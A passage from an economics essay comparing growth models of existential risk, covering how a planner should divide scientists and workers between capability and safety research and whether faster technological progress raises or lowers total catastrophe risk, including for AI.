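Ḃ = S_b^λ · B^φ

where S_a and S_b are the numbers of capability and safety scientists.

As before, λ reflects how much scientists in the same field hinder one another. It is 0.3 in Aschenbrenner's simulation, so twice as many scientists produce only 23 percent more ideas. The exponent φ measures how far existing ideas help scientists find new ones. If φ is 0, existing ideas make no difference, and if it is below 0, each discovery makes the next one harder. In the simulation φ is 5/6, so a field with twice as many existing ideas produces about 78 percent more new ones a year with the same number of scientists.

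Both authors require φ to be below 1, so a field needs ever more scientists to keep its stock of ideas growing at a constant percentage rate. If a constant share of the population works in the field, the stock grows in the long run at λn/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. With Aschenbrenner's values and a population growing by 1 percent a year, the stock grows by 1.8 percent a year.

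Workers put the ideas to use. Each sector's output is its number of workers multiplied by its stock of ideas raised to a power α, which is 1 in both authors' simulations. The planner must therefore decide how to divide the scientists, how to divide the workers, and how many people should be scientists.

### What a fixed share achieves

Both authors start with the fixed-share rule as a benchmark. In Aschenbrenner's version, the hazard rate then grows in the long run at

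(ε − β)(g + n)

a year, where g is the growth rate of output per person. The population growth rate appears because his hazard depends on total output and total protection. A constant safety share is therefore enough only if β exceeds ε.

His simulation uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. With g at 1.8 percent and n at 1 percent, the hazard would grow by 0.28 percent a year. Even at that slow rate, a hazard that started at 0.1 percent a year would leave about a 34 percent chance of surviving 500 years and less than a half-percent chance of surviving 1,000. If the exponents were swapped, the hazard would instead shrink by 0.28 percent a year, and the chance of surviving forever would be about 70 percent.

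The size of the fixed share does not appear in the formula. With Aschenbrenner's values, if a society permanently raised the safety share of both its workers and its scientists from 5 to 10 percent, the hazard would eventually be about 47 percent lower than otherwise. It would still grow by 0.28 percent a year, so the larger share would only postpone each level of danger by about 230 years.

In Jones's model, the hazard is an individual's risk of death, h^(−β), where h is the protection each person buys, such as medicines, seat belts and fences around swimming pools. Consumption doesn't raise this risk. Any fixed share of scientists and workers in the life-saving sector is enough to keep h growing, so the death rate falls towards zero. But a planner would choose a fixed share only by coincidence, because the value of further protection changes as people get richer and safer.

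### The planner's condition for workers

The planner maximizes a typical person's expected utility over time, discounted at a rate ρ. In both models she gives no weight to population growth. To divide the workers, she compares what one more worker would achieve in each sector.

Let ℓ be the fraction of workers who produce consumption goods, and let ṽ be the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. δ is again a yearly hazard rate, so δṽ is a person's expected loss from a year's danger, as a multiple of that year's consumption. With a hazard of 0.1 percent and a ṽ of 200, δṽ is 0.2, or 20 percent of a year's consumption.

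The comparison then takes three steps:

1. One percent more protection lowers the hazard by β percent, which is worth βδṽ percent of consumption.
2. One percent more consumption is worth 1 percent of consumption, but it also raises the hazard by ε percent. Its net value is 1 − εδṽ percent.
3. A worker adds a larger percentage to a small sector than to a large one. Her contribution is proportional to 1/(1 − ℓ) in protection and to 1/ℓ in consumption.

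The division is right when moving one more worker gains nothing:

βδṽ/(1 − ℓ) = (1 − εδṽ)/ℓ

Rearranging this gives Aschenbrenner's condition,

(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = βδṽ/(1 − εδṽ)

The left side is the number of safety workers for each consumption worker. Jones's condition is the same but has no denominator, because consumption has no side effect in his model. His condition has the same form as the rule he later used for AI safety budgets. The next table gives the share of workers in safety when β is 0.5 and ε is either 0.5 or 0.

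| δṽ | Consumption raises the hazard (ε = 0.5) | Consumption is harmless (ε = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 47% |

Whether consumption contributes to the danger hardly matters when the loss from the danger equals only a tenth of people's consumption, but it matters a great deal when the danger is large. If consumption does contribute, moving a worker to safety helps in two ways, because she produces protection and stops producing dangerous output. In Aschenbrenner's model, though not in Jones's, δṽ must stay below 1/ε, which is 2 in this example. At that limit, the loss of life from an extra unit of consumption would cancel out the enjoyment it adds, and the planner would want less consumption.

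The planner moves workers into safety whenever δṽ rises. This can happen because the hazard increases, because people get richer (which raises the value-of-life ratio if γ is above 1), or because the planner becomes more patient. Aschenbrenner calculates that, for people who are fairly well off and face a low hazard, halving the discount rate roughly doubles ṽ. Starting from a discount rate of 2 percent, doubling everyone's consumption raises ṽ as much as cutting the rate to 1.41 percent if γ is 1.5, to 1 percent if γ is 2, and to 0.25 percent if γ is 4. Rising incomes could therefore raise the safety share a great deal even if people don't come to care more about the distant future.

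The exact formula divides the value-of-life ratio by ρ + δ minus the growth rate of the value of life. In Aschenbrenner's draft, the last two terms have the wrong signs. The error changes the level at which the hazard settles when γ is below 1, but the equations behind his simulation use the correct signs.

### The extra factor for scientists

A worker produces protection this year, but a scientist's ideas last, so the planner has to compare what each field's new ideas will be worth over time. The ratio of safety scientists to capability scientists should be

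S_b/S_a = βδṽ/(1 − εδṽ) × (D_a/D_b) × (g_B/g_A)

The first term is the workers' ratio. In the last term, g_B and g_A are the yearly growth rates of the two stocks of ideas. If safety research adds 2 percent a year to the stock of safety ideas and capability research adds 1 percent a year to the stock of capability ideas, the planner should employ relatively more safety scientists, all else equal.

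The middle term converts a lasting stream of benefits into a present value. For each field, D is the discount rate ρ, minus the rate at which the value of a single idea is rising, minus φ times the growth rate of the field's stock of ideas. The φ term reflects how much today's ideas help later research. A lower D gives an idea a higher present value. If safety ideas will become more valuable relative to capability ideas, D_b is lower than D_a, and the planner employs more safety scientists before that happens.

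When the two fields are growing equally fast and their ideas are gaining value equally fast, both ratios equal 1, and the planner divides scientists as she divides workers. Before then, the two divisions can differ considerably. In Jones's simulation, 36 percent of today's workers but only 21 percent of today's scientists are in the life-saving sector, which implies an extra factor of about 0.47. Capability ideas are growing much faster than life-saving ideas, which lowers the factor. Applying the workers' condition directly to researchers would therefore overestimate the safety share that Jones's planner wants today.

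### Where the shares end up

In Jones's model, protection lowers the hazard, δ, at a speed set by β, while wealth raises the value of life relative to consumption, ṽ, at a speed set by γ − 1. If γ is greater than 1 + β, ṽ rises faster than δ falls, and the safety share of both workers and scientists tends to one. If γ is less than 1 + β, the hazard falls so fast that further protection isn't worth the labor it takes, and both shares tend to zero. The shares settle between zero and one only if γ is exactly 1 + β.

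Jones estimates β for health from two American trends. Between 1960 and 2007, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percent a year while inflation-adjusted health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 0.29. He thinks this is probably too high, since it is based on attributing the whole fall in mortality to health spending, and his earlier, more careful study gave 0.10 to 0.25. On these figures, the safety share rises towards one if γ is above about 1.3, which is within the range of common estimates.

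Aschenbrenner's model has more cases, because the scale effect also matters.

| | Fixed share | Planner, low γ | Planner, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| β above ε | Hazard falls to zero | Safety share tends to zero, hazard falls to zero | Safety share tends to one, hazard falls to zero |
| β somewhat below ε | Hazard grows without limit | Safety share tends to one, hazard settles at a constant | Safety share tends to one, hazard rises and then falls to zero |
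| β far below ε | Hazard grows without limit | No division prevents catastrophe | No division prevents catastrophe |

If β is above ε, civilisation has a chance of lasting as long as the planner always puts some people into safety. The number of safety scientists can grow even if their share tends to zero, because the population grows faster than the share shrinks. The value of γ that separates the two columns in this row depends on the other exponents. With ε at 0.3, β at 0.4 and the research exponents from his simulation, it is about 1.16.

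If β is somewhat below ε, the planner can succeed where a fixed share fails. Protection has to grow faster than consumption forever, so she keeps moving people into safety, and δṽ rises towards its limit of 1/ε. Once δṽ is close to that limit, the hazard δ must fall by about the same percentage as ṽ rises. With γ above 1, ṽ keeps rising as people get richer, so the hazard keeps falling, fast enough that its total over all future years is finite. With γ below 1, ṽ stops rising and the hazard stops falling, so catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ exactly 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

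Capability work continues even as the share of scientists working on safety tends to one. With the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation, his formulas imply that the fraction of scientists doing capability work eventually shrinks by about 0.47 percent a year, halving roughly every 150 years. The number of capability scientists still rises, because the population grows by 1 percent a year. Consumption per person keeps growing, but by about 0.5 percent a year, when 1.8 percent would be feasible.

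### When no division is enough

In the bottom row of the table, even a planner who puts nearly everyone into safety cannot stop the hazard from growing. Suppose she also holds consumption per person constant. The growing population still raises total consumption and total protection by n percent a year, which raises the hazard by (ε − β)n. New safety ideas lower it by β·αλn/(1 − φ). The population growth rate cancels, so she fails if

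(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

The right side measures how strongly a growing number of scientists raises productivity. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for the economy as a whole. At 2, catastrophe is unavoidable if β is less than a third of ε. At 0.5, it is unavoidable if β is less than two thirds of ε. With the exponents used earlier to illustrate the hazard function, ε = 1 and β = 0.5, the left side is 1, so whether catastrophe is unavoidable depends on where in that range the right side falls.

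Stopping population growth would not help, because the growth of safety ideas depends on population growth, and the hazard would stay at whatever level it had reached. Letting consumption fall forever would contain the hazard, but people would eventually become so poor that they would prefer death.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that progress comes only from a growing population. If safety technology kept improving with a constant population, as it might if machines did more of the research, a planner could hold consumption constant and the hazard would fall whatever the values of ε and β. In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology grow at a constant rate, and their planner chooses only how much of the feasible consumption to give up for safety. By assumption, a society that kept its consumption constant would become safer as its technology advanced,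 so the case in which nothing works does not arise. The hazard can still rise and then fall, but this version does not model the scientists, so it cannot be used to divide researchers between two fields. Thorstad criticised the model in the earlier draft, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new one withstands his criticism.

### Which case describes the world

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably greater than β. Output has grown many times over in the past century, and he argues that the danger to civilisation has grown too, with nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pathogens. The share of output that goes to safety also seems to have risen. If protection grew faster than output and the hazard still increased, ε must exceed β in his formula.

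The inference is valid, but its premises are weak. He found no good data on safety spending, and his main evidence for the rising hazard is a statement from the group that runs the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. He also says that a century or two ago people spent almost nothing on reducing existential risk. His formula implies that a society with no protection would have faced an unlimited hazard, yet before 1945 people could have done little to destroy themselves. The formula evidently can't describe how a new danger first appears, and the history he appeals to consists largely of new dangers.

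The exponents may not be constants either. *Book Review*, a forum essay that collects objections to Aschenbrenner's paper, says the hazard will depend on which technologies people develop first, how dangerous they turn out to be and how stable institutions are. It also asks whether people could choose safer technologies, for example by using only simpler computing instead of AI. In the model, this would amount to lowering ε, which the planner can't do. If ε fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in Aschenbrenner's simulation, it would equal β, and a fixed split of scientists would hold the hazard constant.

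### The simulated paths

Both authors also calculate the planner's choices year by year. They start near the long-run outcome, run the equations backwards in time, and adjust the uncertain values until one year on the path resembles the present.

| | Jones | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| β | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| ε | none | 0.4 |
| Value-of-life ratio today | about 3.5 | about 4 |
| Workers in safety today | 36% | about 5% |
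| Scientists in safety today | 21% | very few |
| Yearly growth in consumption per person today | 1.6% | about 1% |

Jones's safety shares are larger partly because his life-saving sector includes most of medicine. He aimed for a year in which 25 percent of scientists worked in that sector, matching health's share of American research spending, and got 21 percent. From then on, the planner keeps moving people out of consumption. Long-run consumption growth falls to 1.3 percent a year, although 3.2 percent would be feasible. In a separate calculation with twelve combinations of plausible values, consumption grows at 33 to 79 percent of its feasible rate, with an average of 56 percent.

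The fit is loose. It requires a β of 0.60, twice the 0.29 that Jones already considered too high for health. With other values of φ, he often found that nearly all of today's scientists should do capability work. He describes the exercise as an illustration and doubts that the actual American division is optimal.

Aschenbrenner aimed for a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a common benchmark in the economics of climate change, and for 95 percent of workers producing consumption goods. These targets are roughly consistent under the planner's condition. If the value of life is steady, a value-of-life ratio of 4 and a discount rate of 2 percent imply a ṽ of about 190, so δṽ is about 0.19. With his exponents, the condition assigns about 6 percent of workers to safety work.

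In Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner moves workers into safety first and scientists only later. The hazard rises at first, because people are still too poor to give up much consumption and the scale effect dominates. Once the safety share is large enough, the hazard starts to fall, eventually by a constant percentage each year. Aschenbrenner compares this with Nancy Stokey's 1998 model, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. The prediction is nearly impossible to test, because the process takes many hundreds of years and someone looking at only a few centuries around the present would probably see only the increase in danger.

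On this path, civilisation has a 19.3 percent chance of surviving forever from today. The cumulative hazard is about 1.65, equal to 1,650 years at today's level of 0.1 percent a year. If the hazard were twice as high throughout, the chance of survival would be about 4 percent, and if it were half as high, about 44 percent. The 19.3 percent should not be used as a forecast, because the starting level is a convention.

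The research exponents matter as much. Aschenbrenner's values make αλ/(1 − φ) equal to 1.8, near the top of the range he cites, although he says the bottom of the range may be more realistic. His formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by about 0.24 percent a year at 1.8, but by only 0.03 percent a year at 0.5. Even if the hazard started falling at the slower rate today, from 0.1 percent, the planner's division would leave some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, but it would be below 3 percent, compared with about 66 percent at the faster rate.

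### If safety research is less productive

Jones and Aschenbrenner give both fields the same λ and φ. Jones does so to make the source of his results clear, and says there is no real evidence of a difference in either direction. For AI, there are at least arguments for a difference. *Book Review* cites the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that an unsafe AI is easier for many people to build in parallel than a safe one. In the model, that would mean a lower λ for safety research.

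Suppose λ is 0.15 for safety and 0.3 for capability, with φ at 5/6 in both. Under a fixed-share rule, safety ideas grow by 0.9 percent a year and capability ideas by 1.8 percent. With population growth included, total protection grows by 1.9 percent and total output by 2.8 percent. A constant safety share is enough only if β exceeds ε by about 47 percent. If productivity were equal, β would only have to be slightly larger than ε.

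The lower λ can also make catastrophe unavoidable. When nearly everyone does safety work, only the productivity of safety research matters, and αλ/(1 − φ) for safety falls from 1.8 to 0.9. With ε at 1 and β at 0.5, catastrophe is avoidable at 1.8 but not at 0.9.

It is less clear what this implies for the safety share today. If extra safety scientists add little, the planner has a reason to employ fewer of them now. But a hazard that is harder to reduce stays higher, which raises δṽ and the value of whatever they do find. A planner who saw slow progress in safety research would also need to know how much another scientist would add before deciding whether to expand the field.

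### If scientists cannot move freely

The planner can turn a capability scientist into a safety scientist instantly and at no cost. Myers's estimates of what it takes to make a scientist change topic show how unrealistic this assumption is, but it distorts the simulated paths only a little. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, the fraction of scientists doing capability work has to shrink by only 0.47 percent a year in the long run. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of scientists retire each year, so the planner could make the change entirely by changing what new scientists train to do.

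Suppose instead that a new technology suddenly raises δṽ from 0.1 to 1, with ε and β both at 0.5 and the extra factor for scientists equal to 1. The safety share should then jump from 5 to 50 percent. In a field of constant size where nobody switched, this would take about 25 years even if every retiring scientist's replacement went into safety. A planner who foresees the jump therefore has reason to train safety scientists before the condition calls for them. In a fast-growing field, newcomers can change the share much sooner.

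A planner can reduce danger faster by reassigning workers than by reassigning scientists. In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard depends on how much the economy produces with its ideas, so producing less lowers it at once. This assumption fits carbon emissions or a stockpile of warheads. It fits a pathogen or an AI system less well if a single copy can cause the catastrophe, because then most of the danger comes from the discovery itself, and the division of scientists matters from the beginning.

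### If there is more than one hazard

A single hazard rate also doesn't show how to divide safety workers among different dangers. The planner's condition extends easily to several dangers if each has its own form of protection. The number of workers on each danger should be proportional to its β times its hazard. If engineered pandemics contributed 0.08 percent a year and AI 0.02 percent, and protection were equally effective against both, four times as many safety workers should work on pandemics as on AI. If β were four times as high for AI, the two should get equal numbers.

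The combined figures can also mislead about whether the total hazard will rise or fall. Suppose that under a fixed-share rule, one danger that causes only 1 percent of today's hazard grows by 0.28 percent a year, while the others shrink by 0.28 percent a year. The total falls for about 820 years, until the small danger overtakes all the others combined, and then rises without limit. So a society could have the right exponents on average and still need to keep raising the safety share in one field.

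A commenter on *Book Review* rejects the idea of total protection, arguing that safety is not a commodity and that safe projects elsewhere cannot offset an unsafe one. This argument is persuasive for accidents that a single laboratory can cause, but weaker for vaccines, disease monitoring or methods for controlling AI, which can protect people from other people's mistakes. For those, the amount of safety research matters, and so does whether the people doing the dangerous work use its results.

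## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

A planner can change how fast technology advances as well as how she divides the people who advance it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slower progress usually isn't safer, even if new technologies cause the danger. Their argument depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it.

### State risk and transition risk

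State risk accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals carry this risk because each year that missiles are ready to launch brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes with each advance to a new level, such as when a virology laboratory creates an unfamiliar pathogen or a company switches on an AI whose effects it can't predict. Freezing technology today would stop transition risk but not state risk.

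Let A be the level of technology and Ȧ the speed at which it rises. With pure state risk, the hazard rate depends only on A, while with pure transition risk it also depends on Ȧ and is zero when Ȧ is zero.

AI probably carries both state risk and transition risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the last stretch of AI development before machines surpass top human experts. In its baseline, the two risks contribute equally to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which is equivalent to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If developers took twice as long over the same advances and the hazard at each level stayed the same, state risk would double and transition risk wouldn't change, so the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5 percent. If they took half as long, it would fall to about 65 percent.

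### Moving faster along the same path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument concerns state risk. Suppose technology must pass through three levels, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent a year, before it reaches a perfectly safe level. A society that spends 20 years at each of the three accumulates a hazard of 0.14 and has an 87 percent chance of reaching the safe level. One that spends 10 years at each accumulates 0.07 and has a 93 percent chance. In year 15 the faster society faces five times the hazard of the slower one, so its citizens might well think that moving faster was a mistake.

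The general version is a change of variables. Cumulative hazard, X, is normally a sum over time, but one can also add it up over levels of technology:

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

In the second integral, each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, which is one divided by the speed, Ȧ. Faster progress makes Ȧ larger at some levels and changes nothing else, so X can't rise. If X was infinite, catastrophe was already certain, and a temporary acceleration leaves X infinite.

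A permanent acceleration can make it possible to survive forever. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 divided by the level of technology. If technology rises by the same amount each year, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. If technology rises with the square of time, the cumulative hazard approaches 0.01 and that chance is 99 percent.

Permanent stagnation, at the opposite extreme, keeps the hazard at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to how it was in 1924. The hazard may well have been lower then, but people would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of the repeats would eventually end in catastrophe.

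The argument does not cover a burst of progress followed by a slump, which could leave people at a dangerous level for longer. It also concerns only the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, not when. If a catastrophe is certain eventually, faster progress can make it happen sooner. A stagnant society with a hazard of 0.01 percent a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that advanced quickly to a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year would last only about 1,000. Anyone who wants to delay the catastrophe would prefer stagnation in that case.

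The change of variables also gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. If every new level of technology is more dangerous than the last, the chance of surviving forever is zero, however fast or slow progress is.

### How the hazard could rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting safety is that richer people will pay more for it. In their 2024 draft, A is the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a fraction x of it. She gives up the rest to lower the hazard, for example by banning risky production or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

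δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The exponents α and β have new meanings here. If people consume everything they can, a 1 percent advance in technology raises the hazard by α percent. A 1 percent cut in the fraction consumed lowers the hazard by about β percent.

With α = 1 and β = 2, the values in their simulation, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people keep consuming everything, but halves it if they hold consumption constant and put the whole gain into safety.

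At first the planner gives up nothing. People are poor enough that extra consumption is worth a great deal, and the future she would protect is worth less than it will be later. The hazard therefore rises as fast as technology allows. She starts to give up consumption when

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

where C is consumption and v is the expected value of civilisation's future, discounted and measured in utility. The left side is what a proportional increase in consumption is worth, and the right side is the harm done by the extra hazard. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while v approaches a ceiling, so δ has to fall. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls with income a Kuznets curve, a term they often use for pollution.

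The simulation sets γ at 1.5 and assumes technology grows by 2 percent a year. Year 0 represents 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year around the present, keeps rising for about another 25 years to a peak near 0.18 percent, and eventually declines by 0.4 percent a year. By then consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year, because the planner devotes most of each year's progress to safety. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation also started from a hazard of 0.1 percent but gave a 19.3 percent chance, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

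Faster growth then helps by shortening the time spent at each level. It also helps by making the future more valuable, so the planner accepts less risk even before the extra wealth arrives. The first effect is modest in the simulation. A sudden ten-year leap today would immediately raise the hazard from about 0.10 to 0.12 percent a year, but it would skip a decade of danger and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

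Growth that is too slow, however, rules out survival. With these exponents, the hazard eventually falls by only about 13 percent each time technology doubles. Survival therefore requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. Steady exponential growth easily meets this condition, but growth by a constant amount each year is too slow.

If γ is 1 or less, the planner never makes people safe enough to have any chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the hazard in their model rises only while people spend nothing on safety, although in reality people already spend something. They can remove this feature without changing the long-run results by assuming that the first safety spending is extremely effective.

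### Whether wealth would really bring safety

Thorstad doubts that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase associated with Carl Sagan for a dangerous period that ends if civilisation survives it. According to the *Summary* of his paper, he thinks the rising and falling curve is the best argument for that view. But Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of the danger, whereas Thorstad attributes the worst risks to new technology, and consuming less doesn't make a society safe if it can make a deadly pathogen.

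The 2024 draft addresses this objection by having technology raise the hazard even if consumption stays a constant fraction of what is possible. It still assumes that β is larger than α, so that people can always lower the hazard by giving up the gains from new technology. If that is false, survival would require consumption to fall towards zero, and speed would make no difference. I think the draft answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but his doubt applies equally well to the assumption about β. Giving up consumption can pay for vaccines and inspections, but it is unclear whether it can always offset knowledge that lets a few people do enormous harm.

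In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Matt Clancy reviews the growth models and says their prediction that societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth as they grow richer seems consistent with the data. The best example so far is rising health spending, which mostly protects the people who pay for it. But protection against extinction benefits everyone, including countries that contribute nothing, so it could lag far behind.

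Carl Shulman objects that people accept so much danger because of rivalry, not poverty. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argues that countries that fear conquest will spend on war and dangerous technology however much they consume. If they overcame such problems and understood the risks, they could already combine high consumption with very little existential risk. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their warheads while they were getting richer, which fits his view better than the idea that safety is a luxury. Firms may behave similarly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every competitor more resources always speeds up the arrival of advanced AI, but can raise or lower the risk it brings.

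Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their result about policy assumes a planner who balances safety and consumption correctly, and cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual governments fall far short of this. They reply that growth still brings safety forward if governments will eventually strike the right balance, so only a severe and lasting failure would make slower progress safer. But a permanent rivalry between great powers would be such a failure. It would remove the main reason to expect the later levels to be safe, though it wouldn't affect the argument about time spent at each level.

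### The growth rate that minimises risk

With transition risk, faster progress doesn't reduce the number of dangerous steps, so its effect on total risk depends on whether taking the steps in quick succession makes each one more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate rise with Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so total risk stays the same, as in Jones's Russian roulette model. If ζ is above 1, faster progress raises total risk. This might happen if laboratories have less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next.

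As a simple example of how the two kinds of risk combine, suppose state risk is 0.4 percent a year at every level, and each advance carries a transition risk of 0.1 percent when there is one advance a year. The table shows the risk accumulated per advance.

| Advances per year | State risk | Total if ζ = 1 | Total if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80% | 0.90% | 0.85% |
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
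| 2 | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| 8 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.85% |

If ζ is 1, faster progress is always safer. If ζ is 2, faster progress lowers risk up to two advances a year and raises it beyond that. If state risk were only 0.1 percent a year, the safest pace would be one advance a year, and with no state risk it would be zero.

The 2024 draft analysed state risk and transition risk separately. Faster progress never raised total risk in the state-risk case, but it could raise or lower total risk in the transition-risk case, where complete stagnation was safest. The December 2025 version weighs the two against each other. Its abstract no longer claims that acceleration typically lowers risk. It says instead that consumption and survival do not conflict below the growth rate that minimises risk. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's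 commentary on the paper, the safest growth rate may be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but any state risk keeps it above zero. Gan similarly describes the 2026 version as separating risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress.

The new formulation is weaker than the old one and easier to defend. It leaves open whether the world is now advancing faster or slower than the safest rate. 2PM overlooks this when it concludes that caution should never mean slowing progress. In the example with ζ = 2, a society making eight advances a year could more than halve its risk per advance by slowing to two a year, even though stagnation would eventually be fatal.

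A planner's response to danger can make fast progress safer than the table suggests. In the 2024 draft, once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, that threshold is 5 instead of 1. Suppose two risky experiments happen at the same time, and people can halve the danger from both by halving consumption for a year. If the experiments happened one after the other, the same reduction would require halving consumption for two years. This example fits wastewater monitoring, which can detect pathogens from any number of laboratories, but not protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect that faster progress would not lower transition risk in some other plausible models.

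A commenter in the thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument for speed fails if the danger ahead is great enough and today's danger is small. If the hazard today is 0.01 percent a year and reaching safety carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a society that stopped advancing now would take almost 14,000 years to accumulate the same risk. Stopping forever still ends in catastrophe, so the example doesn't refute the argument about surviving forever. But stopping gives many generations a better chance than they would have had, and it leaves time to find a less dangerous route to safety.

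Because progress also has benefits, a pace faster than the safest one may be better overall. With growth of 2 percent a year, bringing all progress forward by one year makes people about 2 percent richer from then on. In Jones's Russian roulette model, with a value-of-life ratio of 6, this gain is worth an extra one-off risk of death of about a third of 1 percent. Below the risk-minimising rate there is no such trade-off, because faster progress brings both wealth and safety.

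### When safety improves on its own clock

All these results about speed assume that technology as a whole accelerates, including the technologies that protect people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard is the level of technology A multiplied by a safety factor x, and x falls with time no matter how fast technology advances:

A = (1 + t)^k

x = (1 + t)^(−2)

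δ = A · x = (1 + t)^(k−2)

A larger k means faster progress. If k is below 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5, it is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or about 13.5 percent. With k = 1.5, the hazard falls only as the inverse square root of time, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The faster society's cumulative hazard reaches 2 by t = 3, as much as the slower society faces over all time.

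The change of variables fails here because the hazard no longer depends only on the level of technology. The slower society reaches A = 2 at t = 3, when x has fallen to 1/16, so its hazard is 0.125. The faster society reaches A = 2 at about t = 0.6, when x is still about 0.4, so its hazard is about 0.79. The faster society spends less time near that level, but its hazard there is more than six times as high.

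If A stands for capability and x for the danger that safety work has not yet removed, raising k means speeding up capability work alone. AI could easily develop this way. Computing power and investment can make models stronger quickly, but researchers may still need time to understand them, and legislators may need years to write rules for them.

*Agreements Have a Clock* has a similar structure. Safety researchers keep learning during a pause, and a year of their research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A one-year pause before the dangerous stretch begins would therefore lower the later cumulative hazard from 1.39 to about 0.50. The pause also adds state risk, but even at the average state hazard of the 18 months of full-speed development that Gan assumes, a year adds only about 0.46. The overall chance of catastrophe still falls from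 75 to about 62 percent. Delay therefore lowers total risk in this model, whereas it raised total risk in the earlier calculation, which held safety knowledge fixed at each level.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result doesn't settle how to divide researchers because, as Gan notes, they treat technology as one-dimensional and study its speed, whereas moving resources between capability and safety changes its direction. The thread about Aschenbrenner's return to the subject makes the related point that most people worried about existential risk are trying to raise the share of resources spent on safety rather than to slow growth.

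The field of 950 capability researchers and 50 safety researchers shows the difference. Suppose capability and protection both accumulate in proportion to the number of people working on each, β in the original hazard function is 0.5, and ζ is 1. The next table shows how four changes would affect the risk from developing the technology to a given level of capability.

| Change | Capability researchers | Safety researchers | State risk | Transition risk |
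|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double both groups | 1,900 | 100 | −50% | none |
| Double capability only | 1,900 | 50 | −29% | +41% |
| Double safety only | 950 | 100 | −29% | −29% |
| Move 50 people to safety | 900 | 100 | −27% | −31% |

Doubling both groups of researchers is the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study. The field then reaches each level of capability in half the time with the same protection, so state risk halves.

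Doubling only the capability researchers also halves the time, but the field arrives with half the protection. State risk still falls here because β is below 1. It would stay the same at β = 1 and double at β = 2. Transition risk rises in every case. Adding 50 safety researchers instead, a nineteenth as many people, would cut state risk by the same 29 percent and also lower transition risk. A planner with 50 people to place who wants to minimise risk should therefore assign them to safety, even if she also thinks the whole field should move faster.

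## Where researchers go when no one plans

A planner with 50 researchers to assign can send them all to safety work. Outside the models, employers decide which projects to pay for, and researchers choose among the available jobs. A company that makes its technology safer protects everyone but earns only what its own customers will pay for that protection. These separate choices can divide researchers very differently than a planner would, even if everyone knows how dangerous the technology is.

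### Clean and dirty technology

Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous modelled this problem for pollution in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, firms make goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power, and each scientist chooses which input to improve. If she succeeds, she earns a temporary monopoly on a better machine, so she picks the input she expects to profit from more.

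The less advanced technology can attract a scientist because its output is scarce and sells at a higher price. But the more advanced technology has more users who might buy her machine, and she can start from better machines, so the same percentage improvement is worth more. When buyers can easily switch between the two technologies' outputs, market size and the head start outweigh the price. Scientists then work on the more advanced technology, which increases its lead.

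If research is equally hard in both fields, and we ignore the small effect of the current year's progress, the expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

(A_c/A_d)^((1 − m)(σ − 1))

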